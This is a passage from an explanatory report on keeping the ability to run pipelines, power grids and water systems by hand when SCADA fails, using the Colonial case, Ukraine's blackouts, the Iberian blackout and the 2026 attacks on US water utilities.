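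Under the same guidance, a company may choose not to run its pipeline by hand at all. If it would stop the pipeline after a catastrophic SCADA failure, it needs only procedures for a controlled shutdown and for monitoring the pipeline's condition afterward. A company that intends to keep some or all of the line running needs a reliable way to monitor and operate it manually. How elaborate that has to be depends on how much service the company wants to maintain, which command and communication systems would survive, where its field staff are, and how they would override the equipment.

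This makes sense for a safety regulator like PHMSA, whose main job is to prevent spills, because a stopped pipeline is usually less likely to spill than one run by people who are out of practice. But a stopped pipeline delivers no fuel, and the rule can fully achieve its safety purpose even as operators lose the ability to run pipelines by hand.

Even at companies that intend to run manually, the yearly test gives each person little practice. If a company with 40 stations samples four of them each year, each station is tested once a decade. Some of the crew will have changed jobs between tests. Arthur and colleagues found a large loss of skill after a single year.

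The rule's training requirements help a little, though they don't require technicians to run a pump station by hand. Under the eCFR text, companies must train controllers to recognise abnormal conditions, using either a simulator or a tabletop exercise in which staff talk through a scenario. Since January 2018, the training has also had to include exercises with the other people controllers would work with in an emergency. Controllers must also have a chance to review the procedures for rarely used ways of running the pipeline before they use them. These requirements should improve coordination, which the experiments suggest is the part of the skill that fades faster.

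### The case against Colonial

On 5 May 2022, almost a year after the shutdown, PHMSA accused Colonial of breaking this rule. It proposed penalties of almost $1 million, of which $846,300 was for failing to test and verify the plan for manual operation. The agency alleged failures at six locations between Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and Linden, New Jersey. It argued that Colonial's "ad-hoc approach" to a manual restart had created the potential for extra risk to the pipeline and further delay, and had made the fuel shortage worse.

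The guidance doesn't make clear how many locations a company has to test. A single drill could reasonably check a communication plan that all its locations share, and PHMSA accepts sampling. But the drill is also supposed to confirm that qualified people can reach the equipment in time, and a successful drill in Georgia is weak evidence that a crew in New Jersey could.

The law firm Vinson & Elkins, which has many energy clients, challenged the agency's case more broadly in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. It argued that the rule requires only a communication plan and doesn't oblige anyone to run a complex pipeline without SCADA, which it doubted was even practicable. It also warned that the penalty could discourage companies from shutting down when an intruder might be about to take control, although the attack had caused no spill.

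The firm is right about the duty to run, and PHMSA's own guidance supports it. But it goes too far in doubting that manual operation is practicable, since Colonial ran Line 4 by hand that same week, though only for a limited time. That also weakens the argument that Colonial had no need to prepare. A company that plans only to shut down can do without a tested plan for manual operation, but Colonial ran part of its system manually, which is safer when rehearsed before an emergency.

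PHMSA's claim about delay is the weakest part of its case. The agency alleged only a potential for delay, and Blount's account suggests the operations team would have chosen to repair the computers anyway. A rehearsed plan might have brought Line 4 back on Saturday instead of Monday, which would have mattered to drivers in Maryland, but it would not have put more fuel in the tanks at Greensboro.

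PHMSA has not reworded the rule since the case. In August 2026, the eCFR listed the rule's last change as January 2017, so companies must still consult the guidance to learn what "manual operation" requires of them.

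## Restoring a power grid without its control computers

Operators have to restart a blacked-out power grid whether or not their computers work, because every hour without power adds to the harm. A pipeline company that loses its remote controls, by contrast, can stop the line and wait.

Besides SCADA, grid operators normally rely on an energy management system (EMS), which uses SCADA's readings to estimate what is happening across the whole network and calculate what would go wrong if a line or generator failed. Operators who lose both systems still have telephones, radios, paper diagrams and people they can send out.

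*Planning Restoration Absent SCADA or EMS* (2017) is the most detailed public account of how operators would restart a grid without its control computers. Staff at FERC, the US regulator that investigated Taum Sauk, wrote it with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. They asked eight volunteer utilities and grid operators how they would recover from a blackout if they lost these computers at the same time.

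### Building islands

Most power stations need electricity to start because their pumps and fans must run before they can generate any. A restart therefore begins with blackstart generators, which can start on their own. The control room phones the plant, and the plant's staff start the generator. At one of the eight organisations, plant staff would start it even if the call were delayed, but they would not connect it to the grid without an instruction.

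Meanwhile, crews drive to the substations on a planned route from that generator to the next power station. They report what they find and wait. The operator reads out a switching step, and the crew repeats it back and carries it out, as in ordinary switching. When a step energizes a section of line, someone at the substation reads the voltage and phones it in. Before ordering the next step, the operator can compare that reading with the voltage engineers calculated when they wrote the plan.

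When power reaches the next station, that station can start too, and the operator begins connecting customers. The connected generators, lines and customers form an island, a small grid separate from any other.

Connecting customers too quickly can black out the island again. Suppose its generators can produce 150 megawatts and are supplying 90, which leaves 60 spare. The next district normally uses 20 megawatts, but after hours without power its heaters and refrigerators all start together, and it draws 40. Connecting it would leave 20 megawatts spare. If the largest generator is supplying 30 and fails, the others could not make up the loss. The operator would do better to start another generator first or connect a smaller block of customers.

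Power station staff also have to keep the island's frequency steady. They do this with their own instruments, and one generator's governor automatically corrects small changes. The control room can learn the frequency by phone.

Several islands can grow at once, and crews join them later. If one runs at 60 cycles a second and its neighbour at 60.1, they drift in and out of step every ten seconds. Specially trained staff at the substation between them watch the instruments and close the breaker when the voltages line up. Closing it at the wrong moment can damage generators.

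All eight organisations told FERC that they could carry out their restoration plans without SCADA or the EMS, but they expected the work to take longer and need more people.

### Where the extra time goes

With SCADA, readings from every substation arrive within seconds or minutes. If a control room instead had to phone 50 substations, at two minutes per call, one person would need 100 minutes, and the earliest readings would be well over an hour old by the end. Five people could do it in 20 minutes. This is why the organisations planned to call extra staff into the control room as well as the field.

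Some utilities would assign "pinners", who mark the state of each line on a paper diagram with coloured pins. One had a "communicator" to organise the readings that crews phoned in. Operators also use conversion tables, because substation meters generally show amperes while control rooms work in megawatts. For a three-phase line, the apparent power is √3 × voltage × current. A reading of 400 amperes on a 138-kilovolt line is about 96 million volt-amperes, or somewhat less than 96 megawatts of useful power.

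The control room can manage a small island this way, but a large, connected grid is much harder. If a line fails, its power moves to other lines, which may then overload. The EMS checks for this automatically. One organisation planned to replace that check with a computer model that it would update every several hours, using readings crews collected by hand. Conditions could change greatly between updates, so operators would presumably have to leave wide safety margins.

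Operators might therefore choose to keep the islands separate. They told FERC that they might also do this if a cyberattack had disabled SCADA and nobody knew whether the problem was fixed. Another failure would then black out one island instead of the whole restored area. But separate islands can't share power, so each needs its own reserve, and some customers may have to wait longer for electricity.

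Much of this manual restoration also depends on computers. The organisations planned to use spreadsheets to track spare capacity, ordinary PCs to model the next step, and digital relays at substations to read voltages. These tools would be useful if the SCADA servers failed, but much less so if staff had reason to distrust every digital device. FERC's team noted that a spreadsheet can be kept as a laminated paper copy, which is a sensible precaution, although doing the arithmetic by hand would be slow.

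The study team also asked what would happen if an attack disabled the digital controls of the generator holding an island's frequency. The organisations would use another generator or, if necessary, rebuild the grid from another island. That works if one controller fails, but not if the same fault has affected every controller, which is the common-cause problem that nuclear regulators worry about.

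### Ukraine in 2015

Ukrainian crews had to restore power without normal controls in December 2015, after intruders used the control systems of three distribution companies to open breakers. The attack affected about 53 substations in the companies' service areas, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020). The intruders also disabled operators' computers and communications with the substations, so the control rooms couldn't simply close the breakers again.

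Field staff went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Idaho National Laboratory says that customers had power again in less than four hours. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* reports outages of up to six hours in some areas, with more than 230,000 people affected. The shorter figure may describe when most customers had power back. Six hours is the safer figure for planning because a utility also has to provide for the last customers to be reconnected.

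Either time is impressive, but the rest of Ukraine's grid was still running, so there was live power on the other side of the open breakers. The crews didn't have to start generators, build power islands or match frequencies. Their success is good evidence that people can reconnect a local network by hand, but only weak evidence that they could restart a national one.

The companies took months to recover their computer systems fully, and in the meantime they ran their networks with reduced remote control. Staffing substations for months is harder than staffing them for the first evening. Keeping one person at each of 53 substations at all times would have taken about 220 people working 40-hour weeks, or about 46 if each person could cover five neighbouring substations. The companies don't appear to have published how many people they used.

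The intruders also flooded customer-service lines with calls, so customers had trouble reporting outages. When SCADA is down, customer reports are one of the few ways operators can learn which streets have lost power.

### Ukraine in 2016

A second attack, in December 2016, hit a single transmission substation near Kyiv. It interrupted about 200 megawatts of demand, more than the 2015 attack, though fewer customers lost power.

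Vsevolod Kovalchuk, acting head of the national grid company Ukrenergo, wrote that engineers had switched to manual mode and begun restoring power within 30 minutes. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev* cites his post in reporting that full power returned in about an hour. Idaho National Laboratory puts the restoration time at 1.25 hours and also credits the switch to manual operation.

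Practice may have helped Ukraine restore power several times faster than it had a year earlier, but the job was also much smaller. Engineers had to deal with one site instead of dozens, and some may already have been there, since half an hour left little time for driving.

### Do richer grids have the staff?

After the 2015 attack, many people in the American power industry argued that Ukraine had recovered quickly because its grid was less automated and it still had workers to send out. They feared that a more modern grid would have neither the manual controls nor the people. Marty Edwards's comment about utilities with sites scattered across several states was a careful version of this argument.

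All eight organisations in FERC's study said they had enough staff to carry out their restoration plans without SCADA, though they didn't intend to staff every substation. When a crew with switching skills finished at one substation, some would send it to the next and leave someone else to read the meters. The meter readers could be line-maintenance or construction workers, who outnumber substation specialists at many utilities. Staff could also watch one substation continuously and inspect others on a regular route from it.

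A rough calculation suggests that a large utility could find enough people to restore power manually after an event like Ukraine's. If a crew of two can reach two substations within four hours, 53 substations require 27 crews, or 54 people. Large American utilities send out far more people than that after a hurricane, though some of the 54 would need to be qualified to switch high-voltage equipment.

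In a blackout across a whole region, utilities can't borrow crews from their neighbours, who need their own. Most of the organisations expected traffic to delay staff on their way to substations, and one had arranged for helicopters. Field crews would usually work 12-hour shifts, with a limit of 16 hours in an emergency. Substations often have a cot or two, but generally lack enough food, water and toilets for people to live there. The hotels where a utility would normally put its crews might also have no electricity.

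FERC's team didn't publish how many workers or substations any of the organisations had, so outsiders can't check what "enough" means. The team also chose organisations it considered competent and experienced with blackouts or severe weather. All eight agreed to take part. They were probably better prepared than a typical utility, and a small company with a few line workers could give a very different answer.

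The evidence came from documents, discussions and site visits, not from a test in which a crew restored part of the grid with SCADA disconnected. By 2016, most of the organisations had practised losing SCADA during normal operation, but only a few had included that loss in their blackout-restoration exercises.

Those few organisations found practical problems during their exercises. One decided to give refresher training to employees who would read meters at substations but didn't normally work there. Crews needed checklists and forms for their readings, and using the forms in a drill helped staff improve them. The exercises also led organisations to consider security escorts for field workers. These problems are fairly easy to fix before a blackout.

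The claim that richer grids lack the staff is therefore too broad. Large utilities can probably repeat what Ukraine did in 2015 if their substations still have usable local controls. It is much less certain whether they could restart an entire region by hand or keep running that way for months. The study is also almost ten years old, and some of the experienced people its authors met have surely retired.

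### The phone call as a control link

Without SCADA, the control room gives switching orders by voice, and crews report the readings that show whether the switching worked the same way. A crew that can't reach the control room may be unable to operate a working breaker safely.

All the organisations in FERC's study had more than one way to talk to their crews and neighbours. Those that ran their own SCADA systems also owned the backup radio systems they used to reach field staff. Ownership matters because a public mobile network may be overloaded in a disaster, and the power company can't decide whose calls get through. Some organisations had arranged priority service on public networks, which helps if the network is working.

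Satellite phones can work when cables are damaged and phone masts are down, but users worried that too many people would need the limited capacity at once. The delay on the line also makes it harder to give orders and repeat them back. Some organisations had stored important numbers in the phones, and some practised using them during restoration exercises. Spending an hour issuing switching instructions over a phone is more useful than quickly checking that it can make a call.

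Communications can fail without an attack or a storm. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) lists two lessons published in June 2026, one about a SCADA failover event and the other about a loss of telecommunications caused by a lack of contractor oversight. A utility that sends its voice calls and SCADA data through the same equipment could lose both because of one contractor's mistake.

The retirement of copper telephone lines may increase this risk. The telephone exchange powers a basic phone over a copper line, so the phone can work during a power cut for as long as the exchange has batteries or fuel. A fibre connection needs powered equipment at the user's end, so replacing a copper line at a control room or substation means adding a battery or generator there to keep the same protection.

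British telephone companies plan to close the old telephone network at the end of January 2027, and American companies are retiring copper too. Copper lines gave some sites backup power that their owners didn't have to buy or maintain, and the owners could easily overlook its loss when the phone company changes the line. Fibre carries more data and isn't affected by electrical interference from high-voltage equipment, so a utility with its own fibre network and well-maintained backup power may be better off than it was with copper. There seems to be no public count of the substations or control rooms that could lose backup power in this way.

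### When the batteries run down

A substation's batteries power its communications equipment and protective relays. Once the batteries are empty, a crew may still be able to operate some breakers mechanically, but it can't safely re-energise a line.

The substations in FERC's study typically had batteries designed to last at least eight hours. All the organisations estimated that restoring their whole system after a widespread blackout could take more than a day, even with SCADA. If power took 20 hours to reach a substation, an eight-hour battery would leave it without a supply for the last 12, including when the crew needed to reconnect it. Crews can make the battery last longer by switching off equipment they don't need, which is another reason to get them there early.

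Control centres and data centres had permanent backup generators, as did some of the substations that would be needed early in a restart. Several organisations had portable generators they could take to other substations. The generators need fuel, which deteriorates in storage. Some organisations regularly tested and replaced their fuel or had contracts for priority deliveries.

One organisation pointed out that a fuel company needs electricity to pump fuel into its delivery trucks, and perhaps also to open the doors of the garage where it parks them. A priority contract is of little use if the company can't fill its trucks or get them out.

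Batteries and fuel have to last until the grid is restored. Restoring it by hand takes longer, so a utility that plans to do so needs more of both.

### The Iberian blackout

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 gives a recent measure of how long a restart takes when operators still have their computers. The mainland grids of both countries went dark at 12:33. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, it was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E's expert panel found a combination of causes, including poor voltage control and generators disconnecting in a cascade, and did not attribute the blackout to a cyberattack or the loss of SCADA.

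Operators in different countries coordinated by direct calls, email and a shared European alert system, according to Power Peak Digest. Digital Substation reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* calls the recovery a masterstroke for an outage of that size.

But operators took until ten in the evening to reconnect almost half of the supply area, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. A site still disconnected then had been without grid power for almost nine and a half hours. A battery lasting exactly eight hours would have run out at about half past eight. Spanish and Portuguese substations may have larger batteries, but an eight-hour battery gives little margin even in a fast recovery with working computers and help from neighbouring grids.

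Mobile phone service also failed in many places during the afternoon as batteries at phone masts ran down. The grid companies had other ways to communicate, so this didn't stop the restoration. The loss of service would have been a much bigger problem for a utility that planned to call in extra staff by mobile several hours into a blackout.

If the operators had also lost SCADA, they would have needed many more calls and many more people at substations. Spain's restoration took 16 hours, and we can't tell from this event how much longer it would have taken without SCADA.

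The blackout also supports the case for automation. A lack of automation contributed to it, according to heise online. Digital Substation reports that the final cascade took about 90 seconds, which is too short for a crew to drive to a substation and leaves even a control-room operator little time to understand what is happening. Better automatic voltage control could make a long manual restoration less likely, but it wouldn't help people carry one out, so utilities still need a plan for when the automation fails.

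The expert panel's final report, published in March 2026, includes recommendations aimed at improving the "robustness and preparedness of restoration processes", as quoted in PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

### What the exercises have tested

North American power companies practise for attacks on the grid in GridEx, an exercise that NERC runs every two years. In the sixth one, in November 2021, the scenario for senior executives also included a widespread loss of landline and mobile phone service, according to Utility Dive.

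HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks* reports that participants found communications became "severely strained" and that the problems could "essentially halt the grid restoration process". This agrees with what the eight organisations had told FERC four years earlier. The finding comes from a simulated emergency, so it doesn't establish how many calls would fail in a real one. Still, it is more credible because the participants included people who would have to place those calls, and they had a reason to present their companies as well prepared.

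The latest exercise, GridEx VIII, was held in November 2025 and involved more than 370 organisations, 48 percent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. NERC published its lessons on 2 March 2026 and plans the next exercise for 2027, the association reported. In Utility Dive's coverage, the main concern was drones, and companies wanted to know which detection equipment they could legally use and what help the government would give them.

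Drones are a reasonable concern, but the published coverage gives no figures for restoring power by hand. Growth in GridEx participation doesn't make up for this, because an organisation can take part by working through a scenario in a meeting room. That is useful for finding out whom to call, but it doesn't show whether a crew can operate a stiff switch in the rain.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, came closer to a live test on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. It set up a small isolated grid there and had utility crews and security specialists try to restart it during a simulated cyberattack. In the November 2018 exercise, they had to work outdoors with real electrical equipment and couldn't assume that their instruments were correct, which is much more demanding than describing a plan in an interview. But DARPA was also testing new tools for detecting intruders and restoring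 communications, so a successful restart wouldn't show what an ordinary utility could do with its existing equipment. The agency doesn't appear to have published a comparison of how long crews took with and without those tools.

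## Water systems run by hand during the 2026 attacks

Attackers interfered with control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026, according to the state count in the City of Minnetonka's *Minnetonka utilities not impacted by cyberattack* (2026). Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI that week. Federal officials suspected Iran, with which the United States was at war, but the government had not officially named a culprit by 12 August (McLaughlin, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). Unlike power companies, which know the date of a GridEx exercise in advance, the water utilities had no notice and had to keep supplying customers while they worked out what had happened.

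### Filling a tower by hand

In many small towns, a pump lifts water from a well, a plant treats it, and a water tower stores it. Gravity then carries the water to the houses. A sensor normally reports the water level in the tower to a controller, which starts the pump when the level drops to a set mark and stops it when the tower is nearly full.

Without the controller, an operator reads the level at the tower, drives to the well and turns the selector switch to "hand". The operator checks that water is flowing and that the chlorine pump has started, then comes back to switch both off before the tower overflows.

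Suppose a tower holds 1,200 cubic metres, the town uses 25 an hour, and the well pump delivers 75. With the pump on, the tower gains 50 cubic metres an hour, so it takes 12 hours to go from half full to full. With the pump off, it takes 24 hours to fall back to half. The operator has to turn the pump on once and off once every day and a half. Someone should check the level more often because water use varies through the day, but two people could do the work.

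A full tower would supply this town for 48 hours without a pump. But if firefighters drew 60 litres a second (216 cubic metres an hour) from the hydrants, the tower would be empty in about five hours.

Treatment needs closer attention than pumping. The controller at the Guelph well adjusts the chlorine to the flow, but an operator working by hand has to set the dose and check the result. To add 1 gram of chlorine to each cubic metre at this town's pumping rate, the operator needs 75 grams an hour, or 0.6 litres of a solution containing 125 grams per litre. A handheld kit can measure the chlorine in a sample within minutes, but a laboratory usually needs about a day to test for bacteria, even with extra staff.

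Operators have less time with sewage. Where a sewer can't run downhill all the way, a lift station collects the sewage in a pit and pumps it up to the next pipe. If the pit has room for 10 more cubic metres and 20 arrive each hour, it will be full half an hour after the pump stops.

### Braham

Braham, a city of about 1,700 people north of Minneapolis, lost the use of its well and treatment plant. An operator noticed on Monday morning that the water tower needed water and the well wasn't supplying any. "There was power — but there was no controls," Mayor Nate George said in MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026). The city asked residents to use less water while the tower supplied them.

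WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* (2026) dates the Braham outage to 13 July, which is almost certainly a mistake. MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026), published on Monday 27 July, reports that the city announced the outage at about 9:30 that morning. The 13th was also a Monday, which may explain the confusion.

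Accounts also differ on how Braham recovered. McLaughlin wrote that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) quotes a statement from the mayor that staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes. The mayor's account is more specific and came from the city within days, so staff probably got the plant back by repairing software, as those at the smaller Polish heating plant did.

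The tower gave them time to do it. It usually holds enough drinking water for two days, according to ASIS's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), which cites CBS News. The margin was probably smaller, because the operator found the fault when the tower was due for a refill. The city hasn't published the water level at the time. Still, 90 minutes is about 3 percent of two days.

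Braham's longer period of manual operation began after the repair. The city kept the plant disconnected from the internet, and its two-person public works department was still running it manually on 4 August, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). George said nobody could change anything at the plant "unless you are physically there inside the plant". The plant was under local control, but the staff may still have been using its own computers. Two people can't staff a plant around the clock for long, though a well that fills a large tower doesn't need constant staffing. George said that hiring a third worker would strain the city's budget.

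### Plymouth

In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 outside Minneapolis, 14 sewage lift stations went offline and two water towers stopped sending pressure readings at about 12:30 a.m. on 27 July, according to CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026). Michael Thompson, the public works director, said the city disconnected its systems from outside networks and "just went to a full manual operation". He told MPR News that staff had to visit the towers and lift stations to make sure they were running properly.

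Crews restored communications on Tuesday afternoon, about a day and a half after the trouble began. The City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026) reported no effect on water levels or quality. Sewage was the more urgent problem. Thompson said it could have backed up into basements if the lift stations had stopped pumping and nobody had found out quickly.

It isn't clear how much of the pumping Plymouth's crews controlled by hand. The city said the fault affected only equipment that relied on the lost communications link, and a lift station can usually start and stop its own pumps without the control room. If most of the stations kept doing so, the crews were mainly visiting them to get the readings the control room was missing.

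If each visit takes 15 minutes including the drive, one crew needs four hours to visit 16 sites, and a lift station could overflow in less time than that. Four crews could visit them all in an hour. Braham's two employees could not have kept up those rounds, but they had one plant to look after and a tower that gave them hours to do it.

Two other Minnesota cities kept their services running. South St. Paul had to operate its drinking-water system manually, according to WNOV (2026). Maple Plain declared a local emergency on 27 July to bring in help quickly, and ended it two days later. The City of Maple Plain (2026) said that staff ran the water and wastewater systems under contingency procedures and that drinking water never stopped flowing.

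### Where the pressure dropped

Some customers in Clayton County, Georgia, lost water when a pump station failed at about 1 a.m. on 27 July, and crews restored the pressure by about 4 a.m., according to WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*. A week later the county's water authority said that unauthorised cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to the disruption", so it is not certain that this was an attack.

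The authority serves more than 250,000 people, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Metro Atlanta water system hit by cyberattack possibly linked to Iran* (2026). Although it is far larger than Braham's public works department, its customers lost water and Braham's didn't. Storage may explain the difference. If a pump station feeds an area directly, with little water stored above it, the pressure drops almost as soon as the pump stops. Three hours is a reasonable time to fix a pump station in the middle of the night, but too long for customers with no stored water to draw on.

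The pressure in a pipe normally keeps groundwater from entering through cracks. When it drops, untreated water can seep in, so the water may be unsafe even after the pumps restart. The authority therefore told customers to boil their water and lifted the advisory on 28 July, after tests showed the water was safe. Manual operation can restore pressure sooner, but customers still have to wait for the tests.

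Unnamed utilities elsewhere reported flooding as well as lost pressure, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The agencies wrote that the harm to each utility depended partly on what the affected equipment did and partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), reported boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", and warned that attackers were targeting water utilities of all sizes.

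The FBI and EPA's comment about manual operation is the best official evidence that it limited the damage in July, because the agencies had reports from many utilities. The evidence would be much stronger if they had published how many utilities could switch to manual operation and how many of those lost service anyway.

### How hard a test was it?

CISA later counted more than 100 water systems targeted in July, the first federal figure for the wave, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Nine of the affected systems were in Michigan, where officials reported no harm to public health. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026) concluded that most affected utilities kept running by switching to manual procedures.

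There isn't enough public information to say that most of the affected systems were run by hand. In Minnesota, only four of the 30 or so affected systems are publicly known, and WNOV reports that the state classifies the others as "nonpublic". Stengle and Tucker (2026) report in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* that the state counted a system as affected once investigators had confirmed malicious activity there, whether or not service suffered. Some of the unnamed utilities may therefore not have had to do anything by hand.

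Stengle and Tucker found no reports of harm to Minnesota residents beyond one city's request to save water for a few hours. Water outages are hard to keep secret, so it is unlikely that many of the unnamed systems failed badly. However, nobody outside the investigation can calculate a success rate for manual operation.

The attacks were also spread thinly across the country. About a third of the roughly 151,000 US water plants serve communities all year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). That is around 50,000, so 100 affected systems would be about one in 500. Many small and medium-sized utilities depend on outside contractors to set up their controls, and a contractor can visit only a few customers a day. If one system in ten had needed a repair in the same week, some towns might have had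 to run their water systems by hand for weeks while they waited for a contractor.

The named utilities also had little or no physical damage. Their staff had lost readings or control, but the pumps still worked. A hand switch can't start a pump with a burnt-out motor. Success over a few days in July is good evidence that small water systems can cope with a short loss of automation, but much weaker evidence that they can cope with a longer loss, one that affects most of a state, or one that breaks equipment.

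### Days and weeks by hand

A few utilities have run by hand for longer than Braham's plant was down. In Minot, North Dakota, ransomware hit a server at the water treatment plant on 14 March 2026, and staff ran the plant by hand for about 16 hours, according to DysruptionHub's *Minot water plant ransomware incident forces manual operations in North Dakota* (2026). DysruptionHub also reports that workers maintained pressure in the city's storage and that officials said the water remained safe. The city manager disclosed the attack in a letter to the council dated 31 March. Other cities may have had similar incidents without announcing them.

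Childersburg, Alabama, ran its water system by hand for much longer. Staff found a problem with a controller on 27 July, switched off the whole SCADA system and began working manually. *Американские водоканалы успешно отбили атаку, просто вернувшись к технологиям прошлого века* (Antipov, 2026) reported on 11 August that SCADA was still off and that the utility expected to spend about two weeks adding protection. The supply wasn't affected. This Russian trade report relies on DysruptionHub, so its account of Childersburg is second-hand.

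| Utility | What staff worked without | Reported time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Minot, North Dakota | A server at the treatment plant | About 16 hours |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Communications with two towers and 14 lift stations | About a day and a half |
| Maple Plain, Minnesota | Some automated controls | Up to two days |
| Braham, Minnesota | Remote control of the plant | At least eight days |
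| Childersburg, Alabama | SCADA | About two weeks |

Braham and Childersburg chose to stay on manual operation longer to keep intruders out while they improved security. They could presumably have reconnected sooner if the work had become too much. A utility that had lost all its computers would not have had that option, and its staff might also have had to work without drawings or records.

Some small utilities have never stopped running their systems by hand. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept remote technology out of his wastewater system because updating and securing it would take too much money, time and expertise. At a plant like his, staff practise manual operation every day because it is how they normally work.

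Other utilities checked their backup arrangements when they heard about the attacks. Albany, Georgia, had no known incident, but its staff reviewed whether the city could keep supplying water without its computerised monitoring, according to The Albany Herald's *Albany reviews water system security after nationwide cyber attacks*.

Utilities may find it harder to keep people who can run the systems by hand than to keep the manual switches. Bonnie Keeler, who directs the University of Minnesota's Water Resources Center, listed an ageing workforce among the problems many cities face. Small water systems seem to have kept more of their manual fallback than Colonial Pipeline had, but they could lose it in the same way.

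### When the screen looks normal

Plymouth's crews knew within minutes that they had lost contact with their sites, which is an obvious reason to send someone out. When readings are false, a tower can drain or a chemical dose can rise while the control room sees nothing unusual, so staff have no reason to go and check. The remote operator at Taum Sauk had the same problem when the gauges came loose and the reservoir overflowed.

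On 22 July, five days before most of that month's incidents, US agencies warned of systems entering unsafe conditions "without notifying operators of the anomalies", in a CISA advisory quoted by the Inquirer. "Operators see normal displays," said Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at the industrial security company Dragos. None of the named cities has described a false reading of this kind in July, so their recoveries are little evidence of how staff would handle one.

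Staff can detect a false reading by checking it against an instrument that doesn't depend on the suspect system. A mechanical pressure gauge at the foot of a tower can be used to check the water level, because every 10 metres of water above the gauge adds about 1 bar. If the screen shows 30 metres, the gauge should read about 2.9 bar. If it reads 2 bar, the water is only about 20 metres above the gauge, and someone should start the pump by hand. A second screen wouldn't help if it got its data from the same controller.

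Sometimes the independent check on a water system comes from a passer-by. In January 2024, a resident of Muleshoe, a Texas city of about 5,000 people, phoned the city to report an overflowing water tank. Staff then discovered that they had largely lost control of the system and took it offline, according to Insurance Journal's *Tiny Texas City Repels Russia-Tied Hackers Eyeing Water System* (2024). In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, an alarm alerted crews, who switched a pumping station to manual control before customers noticed anything (Fortune, 2024). An alarm alerts staff faster than a resident would, but only if it keeps working when the rest of the system fails.

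How often staff need to check depends on how quickly an error can hurt someone. If an operator compares the gauge with the screen once a day, a false reading will go unnoticed for 12 hours on average, and 24 at most. A town with two days of stored water can tolerate that. A wrong chlorine dose is more urgent, because the water may reach customers within hours. For chemicals, it is safer to limit the dose physically as well, for example with a feed pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount.

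### Rules for plants that run unattended

The state rules on unattended treatment plants already include some of these protections, such as Wisconsin's daily visits and Minnesota's requirements for stored water and a standby operator. Minnesota's policy is part of the Ten States Standards, shared by states around the Great Lakes and upper Mississippi.

The Minnesota policy applies to plants that treat surface water, such as rivers and lakes. Braham uses a well, so the policy probably isn't the reason its tower holds two days' supply. But the city's experience supports the storage requirement, since the tower protected residents before anyone had diagnosed the fault.

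Minnesota's automatic shutdown can keep bad water from reaching customers, but only if the alarm that triggers it receives an accurate reading. An operator making Wisconsin's daily visit may catch a false reading if they take a measurement at the plant instead of just looking at the screen.

These conditions apply to one plant at a time, whereas the July attacks affected dozens of systems at once. Suppose one standby operator covers three towns, each half an hour's drive from the next, and all three plants stop. If each repair takes 90 minutes, as Braham's did, the operator reaches the first plant after half an hour and the third after four and a half hours. A town with two days of water in its tower can wait that long. An area where the pressure drops as soon as the pump stops would already have had low pressure for four and a half hours when the operator arrived.

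## Rules and guidance on keeping manual operation

The state rules on unattended water plants don't establish whether anyone can still run the plant by hand. Governments can advise utilities to keep that ability, require them to write a plan for using it, or require them to prove it in a test. Advice isn't binding, and staff can write a plan without checking the equipment, so only a test shows that the manual controls still work and that the crew knows how to run the plant with them.

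The US government has issued a lot of advice on manual operation since May 2025, but it doesn't appear to have added any requirement to plan for manual operation or test it.

### What American agencies advise

In May 2025, CISA, the FBI, the EPA and the Department of Energy recommended five protections for operational technology (OT) in *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025). Four are to take OT off the public internet, change default passwords, secure remote access, and separate OT from the office network. The fifth is to "practice and maintain the ability to operate OT systems manually". The agencies said this ability is vital immediately after an incident. They also told operators to routinely test recovery plans, fail-safe mechanisms, software backups and standby systems.

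The document doesn't specify how often crews should practise manual operation, for how long, or with how many people. For each of the four computer protections, it cites numbered items from CISA's Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum list of protections for all organisations. It cites none for manual operation, so a utility that used the goals as its checklist could easily overlook it.

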